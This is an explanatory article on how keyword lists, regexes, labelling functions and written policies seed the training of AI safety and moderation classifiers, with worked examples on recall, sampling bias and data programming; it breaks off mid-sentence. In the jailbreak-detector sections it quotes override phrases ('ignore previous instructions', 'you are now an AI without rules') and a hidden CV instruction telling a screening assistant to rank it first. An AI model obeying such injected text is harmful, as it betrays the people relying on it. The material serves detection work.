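# The role of hand-written rules in bootstrapping learned AI safety classifiers

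## What safety classifiers are and where hand-written rules enter them

A safety classifier is a trained model that labels text as harmful or harmless, as an attempted jailbreak, or as a refusal. Social media companies run these classifiers on posts, and AI companies run them on chatbot prompts and replies. A classifier that screens another model's inputs or outputs is called a guard model, and it is usually a fine-tuned language model itself.

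A classifier learns from labelled examples, and somebody has to find the first ones. That person usually starts by writing a list of slurs, a pattern that matches "ignore previous instructions", or a few pages of policy. A seed rule is a hand-written rule that chooses, labels or generates a classifier's early training examples. Seed rules are quick to write but crude, since nobody can list every way of threatening a person. The important question is how much of this crudeness remains in the finished classifier.

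### Three kinds of classifier

A content moderation classifier decides whether text is harmful. It should flag a post that calls a religious group vermin and pass one that complains about rats.

A jailbreak detector looks for attacks on the model. Meta's Prompt Guard, a small classifier described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), separates direct jailbreaks from indirect prompt injections. In a direct jailbreak, the user tries to override the model's safety training or instructions, for example by writing "you are now an AI without rules". In an indirect prompt injection, the instructions are inside material the model processes, such as a CV with a hidden line telling a screening assistant to rank it first.

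A refusal detector labels a model's reply as a refusal or a non-refusal. A reply such as "I can't help with that" counts as a refusal, unlike a set of instructions. Developers use refusal detectors to measure, for example, how often a model refuses harmless requests.

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a small guard model that predicts prompt safety, response safety, refusal, 14 categories of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies in a single pass. Hand-written rules then combine these predictions. For example, one rule counts a response as safe if the model labels it a refusal, even if the model also labels it unsafe.

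### Reading a classifier's scores

Most classifiers produce a score, and the system flags everything that scores at or above a threshold. GLiGuard, for instance, assigns a harm category when its score reaches 0.5.

| | Harmful (100) | Harmless (9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 of 278, or 29%. Even with an FPR of only 2%, the classifier wrongly flags more than two harmless items for every harmful one it catches.

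The culprit is the base rate, the share of harmful items in the traffic. With $\pi$ for the base rate, $R$ for recall and $F$ for the FPR,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the situation to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Positive cases are seldom that rare in research datasets. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, examined 63 public datasets and found that on average 36.7% of the content was abusive, while they put the real-world share at probably under 1%. At a base rate of 36.7%, the same invented classifier described above would have a precision of 96%.

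AUROC does not depend on the base rate or the threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A classifier can therefore have a good AUROC and a badly chosen threshold. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, on regulatory compliance cases, which it was not trained for. Its AUROC was 0.908, but at its own threshold its F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.158. Resetting the threshold using ten labelled pairs raised F1 to 0.804.

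Precision and recall can also differ widely in a live system. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and judged 2.7% of them unsafe. On these posts, Bluesky's own moderation, part automated and part human, had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12. It flagged no safe posts but missed nearly nine in ten unsafe ones. The recall figure is rough because the sample contained fewer than thirty unsafe posts.

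### The cold-start problem

The same rarity makes training examples hard to find. For *HateDay* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues had annotators label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day. On average, 0.7% were hateful, and the share stayed below 2% in every language and country sampled. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier, reports even lower rates for some harms, with 0.04% of sampled user prompts involving self-harm and 0.017% involving hateful threats.

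At a base rate of 1%, a team that labels 10,000 random items gets about 100 harmful ones. If a keyword filter with 20% precision picks the 10,000 items instead, about 2,000 are harmful. That is twenty times as many for the same money, and random sampling would need 200,000 labels to match it. At the rate OpenAI observed for self-harm, 10,000 random items would include four examples.

In *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro et al., 2024), three annotators labeled each of 30,000 random Nigerian tweets and found around 48 hateful ones (0.16%). The project also used 89 hate-related keywords and 45 words for frequently targeted communities to help select 1,607 tweets. About a third of these, some 500, were hateful, though the sample was only about a twentieth the size of the random one.

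The drawback is that the filter misses harmful posts. Suppose a pool of a million posts contains 10,000 harmful ones, and the filter matches 20,000 posts. At 20% precision, it finds 4,000 harmful posts, a recall of 40%. The other 6,000 never reach an annotator, however many labels the team buys. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of both missed hate and false matches. A sneer that anyone who holds all three branches of government and still achieves nothing "must be a republican" is labeled hateful in the paper's data, though it contains no hate word. A harmless tweet objecting to the word "black" as a label for people matches a word list.

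Once a first classifier exists, it can help find more training examples through active learning. The current classifier scores a large pool of unlabelled text, and people label items whose scores are uncertain or suggest harm. Markov and colleagues found that this captured up to 22 times as many undesired samples of rare kinds. But the examples used to train the first classifier have to come from somewhere else.

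### Kinds of rule, and the four places they act

The simplest rule is a word list, which is called a blocklist when a listed word triggers an action such as removal or further review. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audits a blocklist that engineers have used to clean web text before training language models on it. The list consists of sexual vocabulary, and a single match is enough to remove a text, so the filter can remove writing by sex educators along with pornography.

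A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that matches any string of a given form. The regex `ignore (all )?previous instructions` matches "ignore previous instructions" and "ignore all previous instructions" but not "disregard what you were told earlier". *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, lists regexes for jailbreak attempts and for personal data such as phone numbers and email addresses.

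Other heuristics measure a property of the text instead of matching patterns in it. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak protection* documents a check that divides a prompt's length by its perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the text, and compares the result with a cut-off. This is still a hand-set rule, with a cut-off of 89.79 in the example configuration.

Written specifications, such as taxonomies, policies and constitutions, state in natural language what is allowed and what is forbidden. They can be long. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's moderation policy and 26,298 in Meta's. A specification can draw distinctions that no word list can. For example, OpenAI's taxonomy excludes a hateful remark from its undesired categories if someone is quoting it in order to comment on it. But a person or a model has to interpret a specification before it can be applied.

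A team can use any of these rules to choose examples, as with the Nigerian keywords, or to label them. A labelling function is a rule that either votes for a label or abstains. For example, it might vote "refusal" if a reply opens with "I'm sorry, but I can't", and abstain otherwise. Training on labels from noisy rules or models, without careful human annotation, is called weak supervision. It does not always help. Markov and colleagues generated synthetic text amounting to twice the size of their existing training set and took many of the labels from the prompts, so text generated from a request for harmful content was labelled harmful. Adding this text made the classifier worse. They suspected that the noise diluted the large set of good labels they already had. If so, the result may not apply to a team that has nothing better.

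Rules can also generate the training examples. To get its first self-harm data, the OpenAI team wrote prompt templates for GPT-3 and filled the slots at random. One resulting prompt specifies a teenage girl described by a friend, an online forum post, average spelling, and the word "camera". It also forbids the phrase "self-harm", to keep a classifier from simply learning the phrase. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a model writes the training data from a constitution, which lists categories of harmful and harmless content. Anthropic still works this way. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to carve out benign uses, made new training data from it and retrained the classifier. In testing, the system then diverted about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a weaker model.

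Finally, a rule can determine which items reach a deployed classifier. Running a large classifier on everything takes a lot of compute, so operators screen items first with a method that takes less. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which this first stage is itself learned and passes only the exchanges it flags to a stronger classifier. If the first stage is a blocklist instead, a harmful message without a listed word never reaches the classifier, so training the classifier further cannot help catch it.

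### Outgrowing the rule or inheriting it

Suppose every harmful example in a training set contains the word "kill" and no harmless example does. The generalisations "the text contains this word" and "the text threatens someone" then both fit the data perfectly. They classify "I'll make sure you never wake up" and "how do I kill a Python process" differently, but the training set contains neither sentence. Which generalisation the learner adopts depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever leads it to some generalisations over others that fit the same data. A language model already trained on a great deal of text has a different bias from a model that counts words.

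If the learner relies on the word, it has taken a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the term for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In text, the shortcut is typically a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label means. It is easy to leave such features in a dataset. Sadhu and colleagues examined seven public benchmarks that test whether a case complies with a stated rule. On four of them, a model that counts words and never sees the rule reached an AUROC of about 0.9 or more. An early version of OpenAI's classifier rated the phrase "black women", on its own, as hateful with high confidence.

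A shortcut produces blind spots, which are kinds of input that a rule or classifier systematically gets wrong. The word list in the example has a blind spot for threats that don't use the word "kill". There are two hypotheses about whether the classifier has it too.

One hypothesis is that the rule is a useful starting point but doesn't limit what the classifier learns. The keywords supply enough examples for the model, using its general knowledge of language, to recognise harm in words that nobody listed. *SoK* takes this view of jailbreak detection, crediting learned models with generalising better to new attempts than rules do. The other hypothesis is that the rule's omissions survive in the learned classifier, where they are harder to see because nobody can inspect millions of weights for gaps as they can a word list. If the same keywords were also used to pick the test set, measured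 recall will overstate true recall.

The Nigerian data partly support both sides. Among the hateful tweets in the keyword sample, only 7.5% contained none of the seed keywords. A classifier trained on that sample was then used to search a pool of 100 million tweets for more, over 25 rounds, with people labelling a batch of its high-scoring tweets each time. A quarter of the tweets it found were hateful, far above the background rate, and 72.5% of those hateful tweets had no seed keyword. The classifier had therefore learned to find hateful tweets beyond the keyword list, though with new human labels in every round. In the random sample, however, 93.8% of hateful tweets had no seed keyword, so even the improved training set over-represented hateful tweets containing the seed keywords.

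Evidence from finished guard models is harder to interpret. Stranisci and colleagues found that the verdicts of three of them agreed with the list of sexual words well above chance (a Cohen's kappa between 0.25 and 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The models could have inherited the rule, but the same pattern would appear if the list and the models each responded independently to sexual content. Distinguishing these explanations requires cases where the rule and the label disagree. A classifier that no longer depends on its rule should catch harmful text about as well without the listed words as with them, and should not flag harmless text because it contains them.

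## Keyword lists that choose which examples get labelled

In keyword sampling, a team writes or borrows a lexicon, searches a platform with it, has people label the matches, and trains a classifier on those labels. The lexicon determines only which posts the annotators read.

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues built a dataset this way in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017). Vidgen and Derczynski count it among the three datasets that dominate the field. The lexicon came from Hatebase, a website that compiles words and phrases internet users have identified as hate speech. The team searched Twitter for these terms and found 33,458 users who had tweeted them. They downloaded these users' timelines, which contained 85.4 million tweets, and randomly selected 25,000 that included a listed term. Three or more crowdworkers labelled each tweet as hate speech,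 offensive but not hateful, or neither. The team told them to consider the context and warned that no single word, however offensive, necessarily made a tweet hateful.

The crowdworkers judged only 5% of the tweets hateful and 76% merely offensive. Some of the rest were innocuous and had matched because Hatebase lists words such as "charlie" and "bird". The human labels therefore corrected much of the lexicon's imprecision, but they could not add hateful tweets that the lexicon had missed.

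Some of the labels were also wrong. Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020), in *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, report that another team questioned 10–15% of the labels in this dataset and in a widely used set of Wikipedia comments. Correcting those labels would still leave the sample skewed, because it would not add any hateful tweets that lack a listed term.

The classifier that Davidson's team trained on this data had an overall F1 of 0.90, but on hate speech alone its recall was 0.61 and its precision 0.44. The hateful tweets it misclassified as harmless tended to contain no slurs or swear words. One said that anyone who isn't an Anglo-Saxon Protestant has no right to be alive in the United States. The team concluded that the field needs training data that is hateful without relying on particular keywords.

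### What a keyword-drawn test set measures

Researchers usually hold back part of a dataset for testing, so the test items come from the same keyword search as the training items. This affects the recall they measure.

Take $N$ harmful posts from real traffic, and let $c$ be the share that contain a listed word. The classifier has recall $R_1$ on those posts and $R_0$ on the others. It catches $cN R_1$ posts with a listed word and $(1-c)N R_0$ without one. Dividing the total by $N$ gives the true recall:

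$$R = cR_1 + (1-c)R_0.$$

Suppose 30% of harmful posts contain a listed word, and the classifier catches 95% of these but only 10% of the rest. Then

$$R = 0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.10 = 0.285 + 0.07 = 0.355.$$

Every harmful post in a test set drawn with the same list contains a listed word, so the measured recall is $R_1$. The team reports 95% for a classifier that misses almost two thirds of the harm. The overstatement is

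$$R_1 - R = (1-c)(R_1 - R_0),$$

or 59.5 percentage points here. It disappears only if the list covers all harmful text or the classifier does equally well without the listed words.

Selecting improvements by test score also favors the wrong ones. Raising $R_1$ from 95% to 100% gives a perfect test score but adds only 1.5 points to true recall, while raising $R_0$ from 10% to 20% adds 7 points and leaves the test score unchanged.

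Estimating $c$ requires a random sample. In the random Nigerian sample, $c$ was roughly 6%, so with the same invented values of $R_1$ and $R_0$, true recall would be about 15%.

The value of $c$ also depends on the length of the list. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, matched two lexicons against 20,000 comments from the platform Civil Comments, of which about 8% were abusive. A lexicon of 2,989 words matched 92% of the abusive comments, but also 79% of the harmless ones. A list of 151 words vetted by native speakers matched 32% of the abusive comments and 15% of the harmless ones. By these figures, about 15% of the short list's matches were abusive, compared with about 9% of the long lexicon's, which is barely above the 8% in the whole sample. Davidson and colleagues advise anyone who must use a lexicon to choose a small, precise one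 over a large one with high recall. This saves labelling effort but lowers $c$, so the classifier's performance depends more on text missing from its training set.

A test set drawn by keyword can overstate a classifier's false positive rate as well as its recall. Every harmless item in the set contains a listed word, and those are the harmless items a classifier is most likely to flag. In ordinary traffic, far fewer harmless posts contain one, at least if the list is short.

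### Three ways to search Twitter

Two later datasets used milder forms of keyword sampling. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues knew that searching for hate words biases a dataset, so in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (2018) they tried what they call boosted random sampling. They collected 32 million tweets from Twitter's public stream in spring 2017, removed spam, and drew most of their sample at random. They then added tweets with strongly negative sentiment and at least one word from Hatebase or a dictionary of swear words. These boosted tweets made up 12.5% of the 80,000 that crowdworkers labelled as abusive, hateful, spam or normal.

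In an equal mix of 10,000 random and 10,000 boosted tweets, nearly half the labels were abusive or hateful, and the random tweets contributed only about four percentage points of that. At those rates, the keyword-based eighth of the full dataset supplied more than half of the harmful examples.

Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, searched mostly with terms that are not offensive in themselves. They built their dataset, OLID, by searching for phrases such as "you are" and "she is", political terms such as "gun control" and "MAGA", and replies to the right-wing news site Breitbart. After a trial on 300 tweets, they dropped terms that returned few offensive tweets, such as "they are". In the full dataset, 21% of the tweets found with "you are" were offensive, as were 38% of those found with "liberals". The highest share,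 59%, came from a search setting that returned tweets Twitter had flagged as unsafe, so that part of OLID reflects what Twitter's filter could recognise.

OLID has 14,100 tweets, about a third of them offensive. Caselli and colleagues relabelled it to separate explicit from implicit abuse and called the result AbuseEval (*I Feel Offended, Don’t Be Abusive!*, 2020).

Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, compared the three datasets using the same keywords, 1,532 slurs from Hatebase and 298 swear words. They sorted the labels into three classes, reserving "abuse" for hate speech and other intentional attacks. The percentages below are calculated from their counts. The Founta column covers a later release with more tweets than the original 80,000.

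| | Davidson and colleagues, 2017 | Founta and colleagues, 2018 | AbuseEval, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 24,783 | 99,996 | 14,100 |
| Abuse, including hate speech | 5.8% | 5.0% | 20.8% |
| Offensive but not abuse | 77.4% | 27.2% | 12.1% |
| Neither | 16.8% | 67.9% | 67.1% |
| Tweets containing a keyword | 99.1% | 31.9% | 14.6% |
| Abuse containing no keyword | 1.5% | 46.2% | 73.9% |

The last row shows that the three searches collected very different amounts of implicit abuse. The Davidson set gives a classifier at most 22 training examples of hate speech without a keyword. AbuseEval is the smallest of the three datasets, but it has 2,163 examples of abuse without a keyword.

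Keywords can be common in a dataset and still be poor predictors of its labels. In the Davidson set, nearly all the harmless tweets contain a keyword too. In the Founta set, however, 83% of the tweets with a keyword are offensive or abusive, compared with 8% of those without. Yin and Zubiaga measure the association between keywords and labels with a chi-squared statistic, which also grows with the size of the dataset. Converting it to Cramér's V, which adjusts for size and runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), gives 0.16 for Davidson, 0.36 for AbuseEval and 0.76 for Founta.

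A program that flagged every tweet containing one of the keywords would have 83% precision and 82% recall on the Founta set, if offensive and abusive tweets both count as harmful. A good score on that set is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has learned more than a word list. The same program would have only 32% recall on AbuseEval.

Yin and Zubiaga then trained BERT, a language model pretrained on general text, on each dataset. All three versions tended strongly to call a tweet harmless if it had no keyword. The Davidson version wrongly flagged harmless tweets with keywords much less often than the other two did, presumably because its training set had so many of them. Labelling a keyword sample can teach a model that a slur isn't enough to make a tweet abusive, but the sample has too few examples of abuse without slurs to teach the model to recognise it.

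Better sampling only partly solved the problem. Sarcasm and stereotypes are harder to learn than swear words, however a team collects its examples. The model trained on AbuseEval, which contains plenty of implicit abuse, recognised a much larger share of implicitly abusive tweets than the other two models did, but it still tended to label tweets harmless when they contained no keyword.

### Topic words and the source of the text

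Searching by topic brings in more implicit abuse, but it lets the classifier use topic words as a shortcut. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined this in a dataset that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy collected in 2016 by searching Twitter for 17 terms likely to occur alongside abuse. Only 44% of its abusive tweets contained a word from a lexicon of abusive words, compared with 76% in the Founta set. Many of the sexist tweets were about women as football commentators, so the words most strongly associated with abuse included "commentator", "football" and "announcer".

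Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but the researchers read the tweets and found that at most 5% were abusive. They also removed 25 topic words from the dataset, and the classifier's F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7. Removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3.

They went on to train a classifier on each of six datasets and test it on the other five:

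| Training data | F1 on the same dataset | F1 on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments, boosted random sampling | 88.2 | 60.3 to 85.8 |
| Founta, boosted random sampling | 87.3 | 61.3 to 84.7 |
| Waseem and Hovy, topic search | 80.5 | 53.0 to 61.7 |

The Founta and Wikipedia classifiers did almost as well on each other's data as on their own, while the Waseem and Hovy classifier did poorly on every dataset but its own. Wiegand and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling, but the search terms can't account for all of it. In the Waseem and Hovy data, more than 70% of the sexist tweets came from two accounts and 99% of the racist ones from a single account, so a classifier could have done well on that dataset by learning how three people write. The datasets also differ in platform and in how they define abuse.

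Razo and Kübler tried to remove the difference in platform by applying both sampling methods to the same text. They drew samples of 20,000 from the Wikipedia comments, either at random or with a list of topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism". They did the same with 1.8 million posts from Civil Comments. The Wikipedia collection already included extra comments by users blocked for personal attacks, so a random draw from it counts as boosted random sampling. Each classifier was an SVM, a standard model, which took counts of words and short phrases as input.

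| Text source | F1 on abuse, boosted random sample | F1 on abuse, topic sample |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 65.6 | 52.0 |
| Civil Comments | 33.7 | 28.9 |

They conclude that the source of the text matters more than the sampling method, and the table supports this. Under boosted random sampling, switching from Wikipedia to Civil Comments lowers the score by 32 points, far more than switching methods within either source. But they also put the effect of sampling at about 1%, which fits only the scores for harmless posts. On abusive posts, topic sampling lowers the score by 13.6 points on Wikipedia and 4.8 on Civil Comments.

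How the topic was defined also mattered. When Razo and Kübler sampled Civil Comments with the single word "Trump", F1 on abuse was 38.9, higher than with the broad topic list or the random sample. The "Trump" sample also had the largest share of abusive posts, which may explain part of the gain.

Their experiment doesn't settle the main worry about seed keywords. It used topic words rather than slurs, and it tested each classifier on posts from the same kind of sample it was trained on. It therefore shows how hard each sample is to learn, but not how much harm a classifier trained on one would miss in ordinary traffic, so it doesn't measure $R_0$ in the recall formula.

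Harmless examples can also be skewed. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, found that 54% of a set of Wikipedia comments were about site-specific topics such as editing, sources and copyright. After they removed these comments and retrained the classifier, it performed as well as before on Wikipedia, and on tweets it got better at both detecting abuse and recognizing harmless text. This fits Razo and Kübler's emphasis on the data source and suggests that fixing the keyword list alone would not make a classifier work everywhere.

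### False flags on African-American English

If a listed word is part of one community's everyday speech, the keyword search also affects whose posts the classifier flags. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained simple word-based classifiers on five Twitter datasets, including the Davidson and Founta sets. They then ran these classifiers on 1.1 million tweets by users whose language resembled African-American English and 14.5 million by users whose language a demographic model associated with white Americans.

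| Training data | Label | African-American-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2017 | Hate | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Davidson, 2017 | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Founta, 2018 | Hate | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Founta, 2018 | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

These are flag rates rather than false positive rates, because nobody had labelled the tweets for abuse. Some of the gap could therefore reflect real differences in content. Other work has measured the errors directly, and *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites a false positive rate of up to 46% for African-American English.

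To see how much of the gap came from particular words, the 2019 study compared only tweets that contained the same word. Most gaps narrowed but did not close. Among tweets with a common sexist insult, the Founta classifier labelled 7.4% of the African-American-aligned ones and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech. Among tweets with the N-word spelled with a final "a", the Davidson classifier labelled 58% of the African-American-aligned ones and 65% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech, but it labelled a larger share of the African-American-aligned ones as offensive.

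Sampling can create such a gap even if every label is correct. Suppose most tweets in African-American English enter a dataset because they contain a swear word, while many in standard English enter because they contain "bird" or "charlie". Annotators correctly label the first group offensive and the second harmless. Ordinary features of the dialect then predict offensiveness in the dataset, although they don't on Twitter as a whole. Davidson and colleagues think something like this happened in the 2017 data. African-American English was over-represented there because some of the Hatebase terms associated with it are more common on Twitter than the other terms on the list.

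Annotators add a bias of their own. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of bias in moderation, describes an experiment by Maarten Sap and colleagues in which annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive after being told its likely dialect. The search terms can't explain this change, because the tweets were the same. The review also describes a later study by Sap's team, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African-American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

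None of these studies measures how much of the gap comes from each cause. That would require having the same annotators label a keyword sample and a random sample, then comparing the classifiers trained on each. A dataset labelled by feminist and anti-racist activists comes closest to testing the annotators' role. A classifier trained on it still labelled African-American-aligned tweets sexist almost twice as often, at 2.3% against 1.2%. The keyword search used to build the dataset could explain this difference, but the activists may also have shared the crowdworkers' biases. Rahman and colleagues cite research that found similar biases in experts and crowdworkers.

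Developers can reduce the bias from annotators by giving them better instructions. To reduce the bias from sampling, they need to add more harmless tweets in the dialect or change how they choose what to label.

### Keyword-sampled data in later models

Relabelling a dataset does not change how its examples were selected. AbuseEval relabels OLID's tweets, so it still reflects ten search settings from 2019. Researchers were still using it in 2025 to study hate speech against identity groups. The Nigerian project of 2024 also started from keywords. Teams can find posts that the keywords miss through active learning, or through pooling, which uses several models to select posts for annotation.

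A guard model trained on a mixture that includes one of these datasets is affected by how that dataset was sampled as well as by its labels. Adding more datasets may help, but Yin and Zubiaga found only small gains in macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three classes) when they trained BERT on two of their three datasets and tested it on the third.

| Test data | Trained on the same dataset | Best single other dataset | Both other datasets |
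|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval | 0.634 | 0.544 | 0.571 |
| Davidson | 0.752 | 0.582 | 0.577 |
| Founta | 0.738 | 0.633 | 0.640 |

Combining datasets helped a little in two cases and hurt slightly in the third. The improvement was larger for abuse as a class than for implicit expressions.

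## Rules that write the labels, and when a classifier can outgrow them

In keyword sampling, people read the posts that the search returned and could label them differently than the keyword suggested. A team that lacks the resources for this can also let its rules assign the labels. The rules' mistakes then enter the training set as wrong labels, which the classifier has to overcome in addition to missing examples.

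*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) turned this practice into a general method. Someone who knows the subject writes a set of labelling functions, such as one that votes "harmful" when a post contains a slur and otherwise abstains. A statistical model, called the label model, estimates how accurate each function is and combines the votes on each item into a probability. An ordinary classifier then learns to predict these probabilities from the text alone, so it can also score text on which every function abstains.

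### Combining the votes

The simplest label model assumes that the functions err independently. If we already know that a post is harmful, one function's vote then tells us nothing about another's. Let $\alpha_i$ be the accuracy of function $i$ when it votes on a balanced pool, and $\pi$ the base rate. The odds that an item is harmful are

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{harmless}\mid\text{votes})}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\;\prod_{i\text{ votes harmful}}\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\;\prod_{i\text{ votes harmless}}\frac{1-\alpha_i}{\alpha_i}.$$

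Abstentions drop out, because the model assumes that a function abstains equally often on harmful and harmless items.

Suppose half the posts in a pool are harmful, so the prior odds are even. A slur list with an accuracy of 0.9 and an insult list with an accuracy of 0.7 both vote "harmful" on a post. A rule that looks for links to news sites, with an accuracy of 0.6, votes "harmless". The odds are

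$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}=14,$$

or 14 to 1, a probability of 93%.

Now suppose the insult list is the slur list plus some milder words. Whenever the slur list matches, the insult list does too, so its vote adds no evidence. The correct odds are $9\times\tfrac{2}{3}=6$ to 1, or 86%. The independent model counts the same word twice. Ratner and colleagues let users declare such dependencies, for example that two functions are near-duplicates or that one corrects another's mistakes. When the task was finding disease names in text, declaring dependencies raised F1 by 2.3 points.

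The prior matters even more. If 1% of traffic is harmful, the same three independent votes give odds of 14 to 99, or a 12% probability of harm. A label model with a prior of even odds will therefore label far too much ordinary traffic as harmful.

A keyword rule usually votes "harmful" or abstains, so an abstention is also weak evidence that the post is harmless. Razo and Kübler's short keyword list matched 32% of abusive comments and 15% of harmless ones. A match therefore multiplies the odds of abuse by 2.1, and a non-match by 0.8. A more general version of the label model can represent the evidence from abstentions.

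Finally, the classifier trains on the probabilities. For the post at 93%, the loss is 0.93 times the loss for a harmful post plus 0.07 times the loss for a harmless one. Posts with uncertain labels therefore shift the classifier's predictions less strongly toward either "harmful" or "harmless".

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The label model needs no true labels to estimate the accuracies, because it can use how often the functions agree. Suppose that the three functions above voted on every post in a balanced pool. Let $a_i=2\alpha_i-1$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. If two functions err independently, their rate of agreement minus their rate of disagreement is $m_{ij}=a_ia_j$. The three accuracies give $a=0.8$, $0.4$ and $0.2$, so the three values of $m$ are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Someone who knew only these three values could work backwards:

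$$a_1=\sqrt{\frac{m_{12}\,m_{13}}{m_{23}}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.32\times0.16}{0.08}}=0.8,$$

which is an accuracy of 0.9 for the slur list. Ratner and colleagues instead choose the accuracies that make the observed votes most likely, which works for any number of functions.

This method fails when rules make the same errors. Suppose the insult list were an exact copy of the slur list. The two copies would always agree, so $m_{12}=1$, and each would have $m=0.16$ with the news rule. The formula would then give $a_1=1$, which means both copies are estimated to be perfect, although they are wrong about one post in ten. The estimate is based only on how often rules agree, and rules that make the same mistakes also agree. Seed rules for harmful text are especially likely to share errors, since the same few people tend to write them all and think of the same obvious words.

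The label model's contribution seems modest. On three fact-extraction tasks, the model improved F1 by an average of 2.34 points over a script that ran the functions in a fixed order and took the first vote. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) cites a benchmark in which most ways of combining rules did not significantly beat a majority vote once the final classifier was trained.

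The whole pipeline can still be very useful. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) turned the method into a software system in *Snorkel*, and reported results 132% better on average than earlier heuristic approaches and within 3.60% of those from large hand-labelled training sets. Most of that value probably comes from the rules and the classifier.

### Moderators' rules at an online shop

In *Exploring Inspiration Sets in a Data Programming Pipeline for Product Moderation* (2021), Winkler, Brugman and colleagues tried the method with professional moderators at bol.com, a large European online shop. The moderators had an hour to write rules from memory for each of six categories of banned product. They wrote between 5 and 15 rules per category, mostly keyword rules for product descriptions.

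They then had half an hour to revise the rules after looking at up to 100 products. The researchers compared three ways of choosing these products: picking ones on which every rule abstained, ones on which the rules disagreed, or ones that a trained classifier got most wrong. The table gives the resulting labels' F2 score, a version of F1 that weights recall more heavily than precision.

| Category | Banned items in test set | First rules | After seeing abstentions | After seeing disagreements | After seeing classifier errors |
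|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 113 of 760 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Illegal wildlife | 20 of 627 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Magnetic balls | 10 of 688 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Weapon-grade knives | 28 of 421 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Smoking and drugs | 21 of 342 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Single-use plastic | 250 of 931 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The first rules worked well for fur and fairly well for plastic, the two categories with the highest share of banned items. They barely worked for wildlife, magnetic balls and knives. The moderator for knives had only basic experience with that category. Looking at items where the rules abstained or disagreed, which requires no labelled data, sometimes helped a great deal, but the biggest improvement was measured on a test set with only ten banned items.

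In most categories, no rule labeled between 31% and 56% of the training data. Data programming normally leaves such items out of the training set. Most of the rules had low precision. The moderators added and changed rules but deleted only one.

Winkler and colleagues put the time for writing and revising the rules at 90 minutes, compared with a week or more for labelling by hand. That is an advantage for a shop that has to react to a new kind of banned product. But they scored the labels, not a classifier trained on them, so the study doesn't show whether a classifier could have made up for rules as poor as those for knives.

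### Random errors and rule errors

Whether a classifier can recover depends less on how many labels are wrong than on which ones. Suppose each label flips with probability $\eta$, whatever the text. If a text $x$ is harmful with probability $p(x)$, it receives the label "harmful" with probability

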